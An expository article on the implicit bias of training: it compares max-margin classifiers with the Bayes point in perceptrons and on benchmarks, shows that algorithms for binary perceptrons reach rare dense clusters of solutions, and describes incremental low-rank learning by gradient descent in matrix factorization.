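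A finite run of gradient descent may not end near either the maximum-margin classifier or the Bayes point. In this example, gradient flow from zero with an exponential loss has the exact solution w₁ = log(1 + 100t)/10 and w₂ = log(1 + t). The direction starts near 5.7 degrees because the longer input dominates the first gradients. It passes the Bayes point at about t = 0.47 and reaches 80.5 degrees at t = 1,000, but only 82.4 degrees at t = 1,000,000.

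### Learning curves in high dimensions

Two training points can be chosen to make either classifier look good or bad. The teacher–student perceptron, which physicists have studied since the 1980s, allows a fairer comparison. A random "teacher" vector labels n random inputs in d dimensions by the sign of its inner product with each, and a "student" learns a linear classifier from these labels. As n and d grow with α = n/d fixed, the student's error converges to (1/π) arccos R, where R is the cosine of the angle between student and teacher.

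For large α, all three errors fall in proportion to 1/α. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, give the constants from earlier work as 0.625 for the Gibbs classifier, 0.5005 for the max-margin classifier (which physicists call the perceptron of maximal stability) and 0.442 for the Bayes classifier. With 100 examples per dimension, the errors are about 0.63%, 0.50% and 0.44%. Physicists first obtained such results with the replica method, which isn't rigorous. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, proved the formula that gives the max-margin constant and compared the result with the Bayes error. Two of them had earlier helped to prove a formula for the Bayes error.

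The Gibbs constant is √2 times the Bayes constant. Suppose every classifier is scaled to length 1, and q is the typical inner product of two posterior samples. A Gibbs student has R = q, because the teacher is statistically another posterior sample. The centre of mass has squared length q and inner product q with the teacher, so it has R = q/√q = √q. For small angles, taking the square root of the cosine divides both the angle and the error by √2. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) finds that the ratio also approaches √2 for large α when the labels are noisy.

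This argument is about the centre of mass but gives the error of the vote. The two agree in high dimensions because w·x is a sum of many small terms. Its distribution across the posterior is therefore nearly Gaussian, with about as much probability above the mean as below. Consistent with this, Watkin (1993) found in *Optimal Learning with a Neural Network* that a single well-trained perceptron can learn a linearly separable rule as well as any possible network.

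The constants also give the distance between the max-margin classifier and the Bayes point. Since the teacher is a posterior sample, its displacement from the Bayes point is on average perpendicular to that of any classifier computed from the data. By Pythagoras, the max-margin classifier and the Bayes point disagree on about √(0.500² − 0.442²)/α ≈ 0.23/α of new inputs, compared with 0.44/α for a random member of the version space and the Bayes point. The max-margin classifier is therefore about half as far from the Bayes point as a typical posterior sample. Nearly all samples lie at almost the same distance from the Bayes point, so the probability that guess and check returns one as close to it as the max-margin classifier approaches zero as d grows. In perceptrons with binary weights, algorithms also find solutions that are exponentially rare.

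If the inputs have equal length, the max-margin classifier is central in the sense that it is farther from the nearest boundary of the version space than any other classifier. Buhot and colleagues found that the Bayes-optimal perceptron lies close to that boundary, even though it predicts better.

Aubin and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to logistic regression. With the best λ for each α, the error was within roughly 0.00001 of the Bayes error. The best λ shrinks as α grows, and with any fixed positive λ, the error eventually falls more slowly than 1/α. The loss function also matters. With least squares and the same kind of penalty, the error falls only as 0.24/√α, even at the best λ.

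Their results also show that the size of the norm can explain little. A standard bound on the error of a max-margin classifier depends on the norm of the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the perceptron problem this norm grows so quickly with α that the bound increases as √α, while the true error falls as 1/α.

### Benchmarks with real data

Herbrich and colleagues simulated a billiard ball bouncing inside the version space and averaged its path to find the Bayes point on real data. They first tried this on artificial problems with ten training points in three dimensions. The Bayes point had an error of 8.0% and the max-margin classifier 15.1% when the version space was long and lopsided, but both errors were about 6% when it had a regular shape.

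Herbrich and colleagues then compared the two on seven benchmark datasets, using a kernel, so both classifiers were linear on transformed inputs. Minka (2001), in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, repeated the comparison on four of the datasets but estimated the Bayes point differently, as the mean of a Gaussian fitted to the posterior. The table shows the average test errors in percent, over 100 random splits of the data for Herbrich and colleagues and 40 for Minka.

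| Dataset | Max-margin (100 splits) | Bayes point (100 splits) | Max-margin (40 splits) | Bayes point (40 splits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 25.4 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 20.3 |
| Thyroid | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Ionosphere | 11.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 9.9 |
| Sonar | 15.4 | 15.9 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
| Diabetes | 33.1 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Waveform | 13.0 | 12.1 | – | – |
| Banana | 16.2 | 15.1 | – | – |

The Bayes point did better on every dataset except sonar, where it did worse in both comparisons. Its advantage is modest but fairly consistent, even though Herbrich and colleagues chose the kernel widths that worked best for the max-margin classifier. Unequal input lengths can't explain the differences, since these kernels give every transformed input a length of 1, so the remaining explanation is the shape of the version space. The random splits reuse the same data, so the statistical tests are only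 a rough guide.

Allowing some training errors narrows the gap. Herbrich and colleagues did this by adding a constant to the diagonal of the matrix of inner products between training inputs, which makes the inputs closer to orthogonal and the version space more regular. With the best constant, the max-margin classifier's error was close to or slightly above the Bayes point's.

On handwritten digits, the two had almost the same error even without this change. The max-margin classifier had an error of 1.4% on MNIST and 4.6% on a set of US postal digits, against 1.46% and 4.73% for the Bayes point. The estimate of the Bayes point was crude because it averaged only ten perceptron solutions per digit, each from a different ordering of the training data. In a smaller test, the error distribution of 1,000 such perceptron solutions was similar in shape to that of posterior samples, apart from a shift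 and a change of scale.

### One large-margin network against a vote of 501

Bernstein and colleagues extended the comparison to neural networks using Gaussian processes. They took a Gaussian process prior over functions and kept only functions with the correct sign at every training input. The average of this posterior is the minimum-norm function through the remaining functions' average outputs at the training inputs. Because these average outputs are hard to compute, the researchers replaced the posterior over training outputs with a simpler one, in which each output has the correct sign and an independent random size. All the average outputs then have equal size, and the Bayes point is the sign of the minimum-norm function through the labels ±1.

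This function is similar to the max-margin classifier but not always identical to it. The max-margin problem requires every output, multiplied by its label, to be at least 1, while interpolation requires it to be exactly 1. The two functions are the same only if the interpolating function also solves the max-margin problem, for instance when every example is a support vector with a positive coefficient.

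Suppose a ReLU network has L layers and random weights of standard deviation σ, and we condition it on outputs of γ times the labels. In the limit of infinite width, its prediction on a new input is the sign of the sum of the minimum-norm function and Gaussian noise proportional to σᴸ/γ. This noise makes posterior samples differ from one another. It shrinks as the normalized margin γ/σᴸ grows, so the samples' predictions approach the sign of the minimum-norm function.

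The task in the experiments was to classify MNIST digits as odd or even. For the Gaussian process, Bernstein and colleagues drew 100,000 functions from the simplified posterior and compared their majority vote with the minimum-norm function. The two had almost exactly the same test error, well below the average error of a single draw.

They also trained 501 finite networks, each with seven layers and a width of 1,000, to fit training outputs with the correct signs but random sizes. They trained one more network to fit the labels multiplied by 100, which gave it a large margin. Its test error was close to that of the majority vote over the 501 small-margin networks, and again well below that of a typical one. In his later thesis, Bernstein describes the performance as similar but not identical, and reports that averaging many small-margin networks of width 2,048 gave about the same accuracy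 as one large-margin network.

An optimizer trained all 501 networks, so they are not posterior samples. That experiment compares one trained network with a vote of other trained networks. Only the Gaussian process experiment draws at random from a posterior, and that posterior is simplified. The large-margin network got its margin from a squared loss with enlarged targets, not from a long run on the logistic loss. Both experiments use one dataset and closely related architectures.

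Bernstein and colleagues also used prior volume to bound the error of a random draw. If P is the prior probability of the version space, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, the Gibbs error is at most

1 − exp(−[log(1/P) + log(2n/δ)]/(n − 1)).

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and P is e^(−200), so that guess and check needs about e^200 tries. With δ = 0.05, a random member then has an error of at most 19%. The bound for the Bayes point is e times larger, or 52%, which is worse than tossing a coin. On MNIST, too, the bound was informative for random draws but not for the minimum-norm function, even though that function made far fewer errors. Volume therefore gives a weaker guarantee for the better-performing single function than for random draws.

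### An atypical function with typical labels

These results support two readings of a preference for large margins. On the first, the preference selects a function that the posterior almost never produces. In the simplified posterior with 1,000 training examples, the chance that a draw has every training output at least one standard deviation from zero is below 10^(−498). A network with a large normalized margin is far out in this tail, and guess and check would not find one in any practical number of tries. Training that produces such a network therefore does not land where most of the posterior's mass lies.

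On the other reading, the posterior still predicts what the network does, because the network labels most inputs as the majority of the posterior does. The Gaussian process experiment and the perceptron constants support this, although the max-margin perceptron's error stays about 13% above that of the majority vote. The quadrant example shows that the agreement can fail badly when inputs differ in length.

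The two readings are compatible, since one is about the function as a whole and the other is about its labels on individual inputs. The evidence for the second is less direct because Bernstein and colleagues compared test errors rather than labels, and two classifiers that are each wrong on 2% of inputs could disagree on as many as 4%. A more direct test would compare labels on inputs where the posterior is divided. If it splits 60 to 40 on an input, guess and check returns the minority label 40% of the time, while a classifier that reproduces the majority vote never returns it.

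## Perceptrons with binary weights, where algorithms find exponentially rare solutions

A binary perceptron is a linear classifier whose N weights are each +1 or −1, so its version space is a set of separate points rather than the single convex cone that real-valued weights give. Practical algorithms find solutions in an exponentially small part of this set of points.

In the standard version, the perceptron has to classify αN patterns, which are random inputs with random labels. After flipping the sign of each input labelled −1, the task is to find a vector W of N signs with W·ξ > 0 for every pattern ξ. The ratio α is the constraint density. Under a uniform prior over the 2^N sign vectors, every solution has the same posterior probability, so a posterior sample is a solution picked uniformly at random. Guessing sign vectors until one works would produce such a sample, but each guess fits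 all the patterns with probability 2^(−αN), which is about 10^(−120) for 1,001 weights and 400 patterns. The solutions can't be ranked by norm, because all sign vectors have the same Euclidean norm, √N, and the same ℓp norm for every other p.

The expected number of solutions is 2^((1−α)N), so when α is above 1 and N is large, there are almost certainly none. The true limit on α, called the storage capacity, is lower. Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that it is about 0.833, and the proof took more than three decades (Gong and Li, 2026, *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*). Theorists often start with the symmetric binary perceptron, which requires |W·ξ| ≤ κ√N for a fixed κ and is easier to analyse because −W is a solution whenever W is.

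### A typical solution has no others nearby

Suppose we fix a sign vector W with 10,001 weights and draw 5,000 random patterns ξ from those that W classifies correctly. W·ξ is then a positive odd number, usually somewhere around 100. Flipping one weight changes W·ξ by 2, up or down with almost equal probability, so a pattern becomes misclassified only if W·ξ falls from 1 to −1. The probability of this is about 0.8% per pattern, so the chance that all 5,000 patterns are still classified correctly is about e^(−40). Across all 10,001 possible flips, the expected number of solutions one flip away is below 10^(−13).

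Flipping k weights changes W·ξ by around √k, which puts a share of the patterns proportional to √(k/N) at risk of misclassification. The chance that all of them stay correctly classified is roughly e^(−c√(kN)) for some constant c. The number of ways to choose k weights also grows with k, but too slowly to offset this falling probability until k reaches some fixed fraction δ of N.

This calculation starts from a solution and draws patterns that fit it, which isn't the same as picking a random solution for given patterns. Gong and Li proved that the conclusion also holds in the second case, at every positive density. With probability close to 1, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within Hamming distance δN, where the Hamming distance is the number of weights that differ. The fraction of solutions with exponentially many others within that distance is even smaller,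 exponentially small in N. Earlier proofs covered only symmetric models.

In other random constraint problems, such as colouring random graphs, solutions freeze in a weaker sense and only at high densities, and known algorithms tend to fail near those densities. By analogy, the binary perceptron should be hard to solve at every density.

### Algorithms end in rare, dense clusters

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, list four heuristic algorithms that solve the problem up to densities between about 0.69 and 0.75, in time that grows almost linearly with the size of the input. Starting from a solution found by one of these algorithms, they ran a random walk that flipped weights while staying within the set of solutions. The walk reached distances proportional to N, whereas a walk from a typical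 solution could not have moved at all.

To describe such solutions, Baldassi and colleagues gave extra weight to those with many others nearby, as measured by the local entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of solutions at a given distance, divided by N. Their non-rigorous replica calculation indicates that dense regions exist at every density of patterns below capacity, and that almost every sign vector close to the centre of such a region is a solution. Up to a pattern density of about 0.77, the dense regions seem to form one huge connected structure, which breaks up above that density. The best algorithms stop working slightly below it.

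Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved part of this picture for low densities. They define a cluster as a maximal set of solutions connected by flipping one weight at a time. For patterns with random ±1 entries and any ε > 0, if α is below some positive constant, then with probability approaching 1 there is a cluster of diameter at least (1 − ε)N, which means it contains solutions that differ in nearly every weight. An algorithm finds a solution in this cluster in on the order of N² steps. In the symmetric model, the diameter is N.

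The algorithm sets most of the weights arbitrarily, then sets the rest in blocks. For each block, it selects the patterns with the worst running totals and chooses each weight by a majority vote of those patterns. To construct the wide cluster, Abbe and colleagues flip the arbitrary weights one at a time, set the blocks again after each flip, and fill in the steps between the resulting solutions.

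They also found a connection with margins that holds at any density. If we require W·ξ ≥ κ√N for some fixed positive κ, instead of W·ξ > 0, then nearly all sign vectors that meet the stricter condition lie in clusters whose diameter is proportional to N. The extra margin leaves room to flip weights. So although the norm of the weights is useless here, the margin helps predict which solutions lie in large clusters.

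### Finding a solution without being able to sample one

Simulated annealing is a less naive way to sample solutions than guess and check. It flips random weights and accepts flips that increase the error, but less and less often as it runs. If it ran slowly enough, it would return every solution with equal probability. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues, 2016) reports that, at a density of 0.3, the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with N. When three copies ran together with an attraction between them, the number of steps grew only as about N^1.7. The attraction favors regions where solutions are dense, because only there can the copies be close together at different solutions.

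*Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (El Alaoui and Gamarnik, 2024) proves that stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly, can't sample approximately uniformly from the solutions at any density. The same holds for Boolean circuits of bounded depth. For the ordinary binary perceptron, *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems* (2025) uses replica calculations to reach a similar conclusion about a diffusion-based sampler.

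An algorithm that can't sample uniformly might still find some special isolated solutions. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, showed that any stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If a stable algorithm finds solutions with probability approaching 1, the probability that its solution is isolated approaches zero.

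Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, proved a stronger result for online algorithms, which set the weights one by one, using only the inputs for the current weight and earlier ones. At every density, such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with vanishing probability. When only the last few weights remain, at most one isolated solution is still possible, so the algorithm must choose each remaining sign correctly without the inputs for later weights.

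In the binary perceptron, nearly all of the posterior's mass is on isolated solutions, but online algorithms, and stable algorithms that reliably solve the problem, have at most a vanishing chance of returning one. Predicting that training ends where most of the solutions are would therefore almost always be wrong. The solutions that make up most of the volume are harder to reach here than in linear regression, where gradient descent from a random start samples the posterior, or in perceptrons with continuous weights, where a simulated billiard ball can sample it.

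Isolated solutions dominate the posterior only because there are exponentially more of them, so a static description can still do better by counting the solutions around each candidate instead of the total number of each kind. Smith and Le's Occam factor favours broad minima in a similar way.

### Which of the algorithms use gradients

Gradient descent can't move directly between sign vectors. The usual workaround, as Baldassi and colleagues described in 2016, keeps a hidden vector of continuous weights and takes their signs to get W. It computes the gradient at W but applies the step to the hidden vector. Processing one pattern at a time this way gives the "clipped perceptron" rule, which fails on random patterns, but two modified versions, SBPI and CP+R, succeed. Training several copies that are pulled towards each other also helps. In a two-layer network with 1,605 binary weights and five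 hidden units, seven coupled copies raised the density that stochastic gradient descent could handle from 0.3 to almost 0.6.

The methods with proofs don't use gradients. One is Kim and Roche's majority vote from 1998, which inspired the algorithm of Abbe and colleagues. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2024) uses techniques for balancing sums of vectors, and *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) uses an online algorithm. The algorithm in *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (Zhang and Li, 2026) lets the weights range from −1 to 1, solves a series of linear programs, and freezes each weight that reaches −1 or 1. Reinforced belief propagation repeatedly estimates the probability that each weight is +1 and gradually pushes the weight towards the more likely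 sign.

| Method | Density reached | Evidence | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote in stages | 0.005 | Proof | No |
| Discrepancy method | 0.1 | Proof | No |
| Online algorithm | 0.327 | Proof | No |
| Iterated linear programs | 0.60 | Proof that relies on a numerical evaluation | No |
| SBPI and CP+R | 0.69–0.75 | Experiments | Modified gradient rule |
| Coupled stochastic gradient descent | At least 0.7 | Experiments | Yes, on hidden weights |
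| Reinforced belief propagation | About 0.75 | Experiments | No |

Methods with nothing else in common also end up in the dense regions, so gradients are not what leads algorithms there. The closest general theory for gradient descent itself is *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026), by Huang, Sellke and Sun. It links the success of Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in the data, to dense, tree-like families of solutions. Zhang and Li count gradient descent among these algorithms and note that nobody has yet computed the resulting threshold for the binary perceptron at zero margin. The workaround with hidden weights takes signs at every step, which is a discontinuous operation, so it isn't clear that the theory covers it.

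### Continuous weights keep the preference but lose the barrier

With continuous weights, a solution that satisfies every inequality strictly remains a solution after any small enough change, so no solution is an isolated point. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2023) compares binary weights with a continuous weight vector of fixed length, in a perceptron with a negative margin, which allows W·ξ to fall somewhat below zero. For margins of zero or more, the continuous problem is convex and its solutions are connected, but a negative margin makes it non-convex.

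Their replica calculations found rare, wide regions of solutions in both models, with the largest-margin solutions in the densest parts. Stochastic gradient descent on the continuous model ended in wide regions, and the local entropy around its endpoints closely matched the theoretical value for a minimum of the loss. No algorithm found solutions with binary weights beyond the density at which the wide regions break up, but algorithms did with continuous weights, because even typical solutions have a large volume of other solutions around them. So gradient descent on the continuous model also tends to end in dense regions, although typical solutions aren't inaccessible as they are with binary weights.

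*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) finds that perceptrons whose weights have a few more levels than binary ones show the same combination of isolated typical solutions and accessible dense regions. Because the number of levels mattered little, Baldassi and colleagues conjectured in 2016 that similar reasoning applies to conventional networks. The 2023 comparison supports this for the dense regions, but only in a one-layer model.

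### Random labels and labels with a pattern

With random labels, every classifier has an error of 50% on new patterns, so this case can't test the volume hypothesis. It shows that algorithms can avoid the bulk of the solutions, but not whether those solutions generalize any worse.

The 2015 experiments also used labels from a "teacher" with binary weights. Typical solutions are isolated in this setting too, and so is the teacher. SBPI's solutions made fewer errors on new inputs than a typical solution, and their error closely matched the calculated value for solutions in the densest regions. The average over all solutions was more accurate still, so SBPI, like the max-margin perceptron, falls between a typical posterior sample and the posterior average in accuracy. A typical solution still does better than chance, so the posterior's mass explains some of the generalization, and the preference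 for dense regions improves it further.

Even when a teacher provides the labels, the inputs are random and have no structure. Baldassi and colleagues also trained multilayer networks with about ten million binary weights on MNIST, using an extended version of CP+R, and reached a test error of 1.25%. A random walk from the trained network again moved a long way through connected solutions, and the solutions it reached later generalized less well than the one training had found. But the walk never leaves its cluster, so it can't show how well isolated solutions would perform on the digits, or whether they outnumber the others. Answering those questions would require random samples from all the networks that fit the images.

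## How gradient descent raises the rank of a matrix factorization one step at a time

Matrix factorization is one of the few models with many solutions whose training we can follow almost step by step. A typical task is matrix completion, filling in the missing entries of a partly observed matrix, such as a table of film ratings. This is a special case of matrix sensing, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknown matrix's entries. In matrix completion, each sum contains a single entry. With fewer measurements than entries, infinitely many matrices fit. We usually choose among them by assuming that the unknown matrix has low rank. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of patterns, each a column times a row, scaled by numbers called singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

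If gradient descent fits the observed entries of a matrix W by adjusting each entry directly, the unobserved entries have zero gradient and never change. If W is instead written as a product W₂W₁ and the two factors are trained, the entries share parameters, so fitting one changes others. This product is a two-layer linear neural network because it applies two weight matrices to an input with no nonlinearity in between, and a product of N factors is likewise a linear network of depth N. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, used such networks to complete random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. The factors were large enough for their product to have any rank, but training with small steps from a start near zero tended towards low rank. When few entries were available, three or four factors recovered the missing ones much more accurately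 than two.

Gradient flow on a product W₂W₁ conserves the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product, the factors follow dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ, so W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ change at the same rate. An initialization is balanced if the difference is zero. The two factors then have the same singular values throughout training, and the singular values of the product are their squares. With N factors, the condition applies to every neighbouring pair, and the singular values of the product are Nth powers of those of the factors.

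In the model w₁w₂ with target 1, gradient flow conserves w₁² − w₂². From the balanced start (0.001, 0.001) it ends at (1, 1), while from (2, 1) it ends near (1.82, 0.55). Any start close to zero is approximately balanced, which is why theorists often assume exact balance.

### A target with every entry observed

Suppose we observe every entry of a symmetric matrix Y with no negative eigenvalues, so its eigenvalues are also its singular values. We set W = UUᵀ, which is balanced automatically, and take a quarter of the sum of squared entries of Y − W as the loss. Its gradient with respect to U is −(Y − W)U, so gradient flow gives

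dU/dt = (Y − W)U and dW/dt = (Y − W)W + W(Y − W).

If U starts at √α times the identity matrix, W starts at α times the identity, which is diagonal in the basis of Y's eigenvectors. The right-hand side is then diagonal too, so W stays diagonal, and each of its singular values σ moves towards its own target s independently of the others:

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

While σ is small, this is close to dσ/dt = 2sσ, so σ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the target s. Large singular values therefore grow first. The exact solution, σ(t) = αs/(α + (s − α)e^(−2st)), reaches half the target at time log((s − α)/α)/(2s).

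For targets 4 and 1 and α = 0.000001, the half-way times are 1.90 and 6.91. At t = 4, the singular values are 4.000 and 0.003, so the model is very close to the best rank-one approximation of Y. A larger start brings the two transitions closer together, until they overlap:

| Starting value α | Half-way time, target 4 | Half-way time, target 1 | Smaller singular value when the larger is at 99% of its target |
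|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 2.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.47 |

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, derived a condition on α that guarantees separate stages. If α is small enough, then for every k there is a time window in which W is within a given error tolerance of the best rank-k approximation of Y. With a tolerance of 0.01 and targets 4 and 1, the condition holds for α below about 0.0002. With targets 4 and 3, it requires α below about 2 × 10^(−18). They also solved the equation for starts that don't line up with Y's eigenvectors and found similar stages.

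When every entry of Y is observed, W converges to Y, so the order of learning affects the result only if training stops early. When entries are missing, training may fit the observed ones before the later singular values have grown, and those values then stay small.

### Depth makes the steps sharper

For any balanced factorization of depth N and any loss that is an analytic function of the product matrix (one that equals its Taylor series near every point, as the squared error does), Arora and colleagues derived the equation

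dσ/dt = −N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩,

where u and v are the singular vectors that belong to σ, and ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ is the rate at which the loss rises with σ. Depth enters only through the factor Nσ^(2 − 2/N), which is 1 for a single matrix, 2σ at depth 2 and 3σ^(4/3) at depth 3. Compared with a singular value of 1, one of 0.001 therefore moves 1,000 times more slowly at depth 2 and 10,000 times more slowly at depth 3, if the loss is equally sensitive to both.

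A single measurement is enough to show how depth changes where gradient flow ends. Suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix that starts at 0.000001 times the identity, and the only measurement requires 2W₁₁ + W₂₂ = 2. All gradients are diagonal, so W stays diagonal and its singular values are W₁₁ and W₂₂. With a single matrix, gradient flow ends with these values at about (0.8, 0.4), the minimum-norm solution, as in linear regression. At depth 2 it ends near (1, 0.001), and at depth 3 near (1, 0.000008). All three solutions fit the measurement exactly, but only the deeper two are close to rank one.

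Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied how small the initial values must be for one to be almost learned before the next has changed much. They found that as the two targets get closer, this threshold shrinks exponentially at depth 2 but only polynomially at greater depths. Suppose the targets are 1.1 and 1, and we want the larger value to reach 90% of its target before the smaller reaches 10% of its own. Solving the equations shows that the values must start no higher than about 4 × 10^(−21) at depth 2 and 0.00009 at depth 3.

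This agrees with the completion experiments of Arora and colleagues. Reducing the standard deviation of the random start from 0.001 to 0.0005 or 0.00025 changed the result at depth 2 but had no noticeable effect at depth 3. However, deeper models take longer to move away from zero. The time grows as log(1/α) at depth 2 and as α^(−1/3) at depth 3, where making α 1,000 times smaller makes the delay ten times as long.

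### Greedy Low-Rank Learning

When entries are missing, the singular vectors also move, and the equations for different singular values no longer separate. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) describes the path for a general convex loss f(W), where W = UUᵀ and U is square. Gradient flow then follows dU/dt = −∇f(W)U. The gradient is zero at U = 0, so training can't start exactly there, unlike in linear regression. Zero is usually a saddle point, a stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions.

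Near zero, the gradient ∇f(W) nearly equals ∇f(0), so the component of U along an eigenvector of −∇f(0) grows as e^(μt), where μ is the eigenvalue. The component with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the rest. If the initialization is small enough, W is almost exactly rank one by the time it is large enough for the gradient to differ noticeably from ∇f(0). W then stays nearly rank one until it approaches a stationary point.

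If −∇f has no positive eigenvalue at this point, it is a global minimum of f, and training ends with a rank-one solution. Otherwise the point is another saddle, and the small remaining components of U start to grow, fastest along the top eigenvector of −∇f there. In the example with targets 4 and 1, −∇f is proportional to Y − W. Its eigenvalues are proportional to 4 and 1 at the start, and to 0 and 1 after the first step.

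Greedy Low-Rank Learning carries out these steps explicitly:

1. Start from W = 0, with no columns in U.
2. Compute the top eigenvector of −∇f(W), and stop if its eigenvalue isn't positive.
3. Add a tiny multiple of this eigenvector to U as a new column.
4. Run gradient descent on all columns until it reaches a stationary point, then return to step 2.

Li and colleagues showed that gradient flow follows the path of this algorithm as its start shrinks to zero, under some assumptions:

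- The largest eigenvalue of −∇f at each saddle is positive and strictly larger than the second largest.
- The deviation from the saddle keeps a non-vanishing share along the top eigenvector as the start shrinks.
- The stationary point reached at rank r is a local minimum among matrices of rank at most r.

The condition on the deviation is easy to check for the first step because it concerns only the starting point. For later steps, it concerns how training arrives at each saddle, and Li and colleagues expected it to hold in general but didn't prove it. They tested the equivalence on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed. Over 20 random starts at each scale, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the starting scale shrank. They used the result to refute a conjecture that gradient flow from a vanishing start minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the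 singular values.

In this limit, the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), the time spent near each saddle grows as log(1/ρ), where ρ is the starting scale, while the time to move to the next saddle doesn't depend on ρ. When ρ is very small, the loss therefore stays on plateaus for nearly the whole run.

Depth also affects how close each step comes to an exactly low-rank matrix. When one rank-one matrix fits the data, Li and colleagues estimate that a depth-2 model started at scale α has leftover singular values of at least order α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the top two eigenvalues of −∇f(0). In their 20 × 20 test problem, these were 6.23 and 5.41, so the exponent was only 0.13, and making α a million times smaller would shrink the leftover values by a factor of about six. At depth 3 or more, they proved that gradient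 flow from a multiple of the identity passes within a distance proportional to α of the rank-one solution, so the same change would shrink the bound by a factor of a million.

### Starts of finite size

The initialization and step size are nonzero in a real run, so a result about the limit where they go to zero doesn't guarantee what the run will do. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2021) gives a guarantee for matrix sensing with small random initialization. It assumes the measurements have the restricted isometry property, meaning they nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Random Gaussian measurements have this property with high probability if there are enough of them.

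Training then has three phases. First, the columns of U line up with the leading eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the measurements, much as in the power method. The model then moves away from the saddles and finally converges towards the true matrix, with a small remaining error. The bound on this error is proportional to α^(21/16), while the number of steps grows only as log(1/α). Starting ten times closer to zero makes the bound about 20 times smaller and adds few steps. Extra columns in U don't spoil the result, and even shorten the alignment phase.

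This theorem is about the endpoint of training. *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proved that the path also goes through the expected stages. The best rank-s solution is the matrix of rank at most s with the lowest training loss. If the true matrix has distinct singular values and the initialization is small enough, gradient descent passes close to the best rank-1 solution, then the best rank-2 solution, and so on up to the true rank. If U has fewer columns than the true rank, training converges to the best rank-s solution, where s is the number of columns.

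The assumptions are much stricter than the conditions in the experiments. Jin and colleagues' theorem allows the measurements to distort matrix sizes by at most 10^(−12), and by even less when neighbouring singular values are close. Matrix completion doesn't have the restricted isometry property, because a rank-one matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved gives measurements of zero. The evidence that training goes through all the stages in matrix completion is therefore mostly experimental.

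None of these guarantees extends to large initializations. *Gradient descent in matrix factorization* (2023) notes that earlier work on incremental learning considered only small ones. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi point out that when the initialization is large enough for the model to behave almost like its linear approximation, training doesn't recover the low-rank matrix even approximately. The scale of the initialization is therefore part of the implicit bias in this model, whereas it has no effect on the limiting direction of a linear classifier trained on separable data.

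### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics in nonlinear networks

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, gradient descent moves from one saddle to the next, and the loss alternates between plateaus and sudden drops. Experiments have also found this in nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) cites reports of several plateaus in deep ReLU networks on supervised and self-supervised tasks, and finds a bias towards low rank in the escape from the first saddle. Theorems about the whole path exist mainly for two-layer networks and simple data. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026), for example, assumes that no two hidden units begin with the same pattern of activity on the training examples. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics over all of training as an open problem.

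*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyzes the first escape in deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU. Gradient flow nearly, but not exactly, conserves balance in these networks near zero, where the activation functions are almost linear. Suppose that r layers, counted from the input, start at a small scale ε and the rest at scale 1. The escape time then doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r − 2)) for r ≥ 3. The total number of layers changes only the constants. Linear networks also have either logarithmic or power-law delays, but which one they have depends on the total depth.

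Their other result limits the analogy with matrix factorization. If the network has a single output and the target combines several nonlinear features, the features grow together as training leaves the first saddle, rather than one after another. The target and the input data fix their proportions. This happens because the network is approximately linear when its weights are near zero, and a linear function with one output has only one direction to learn. The result covers only the escape from the first saddle, so training might still separate the features later.

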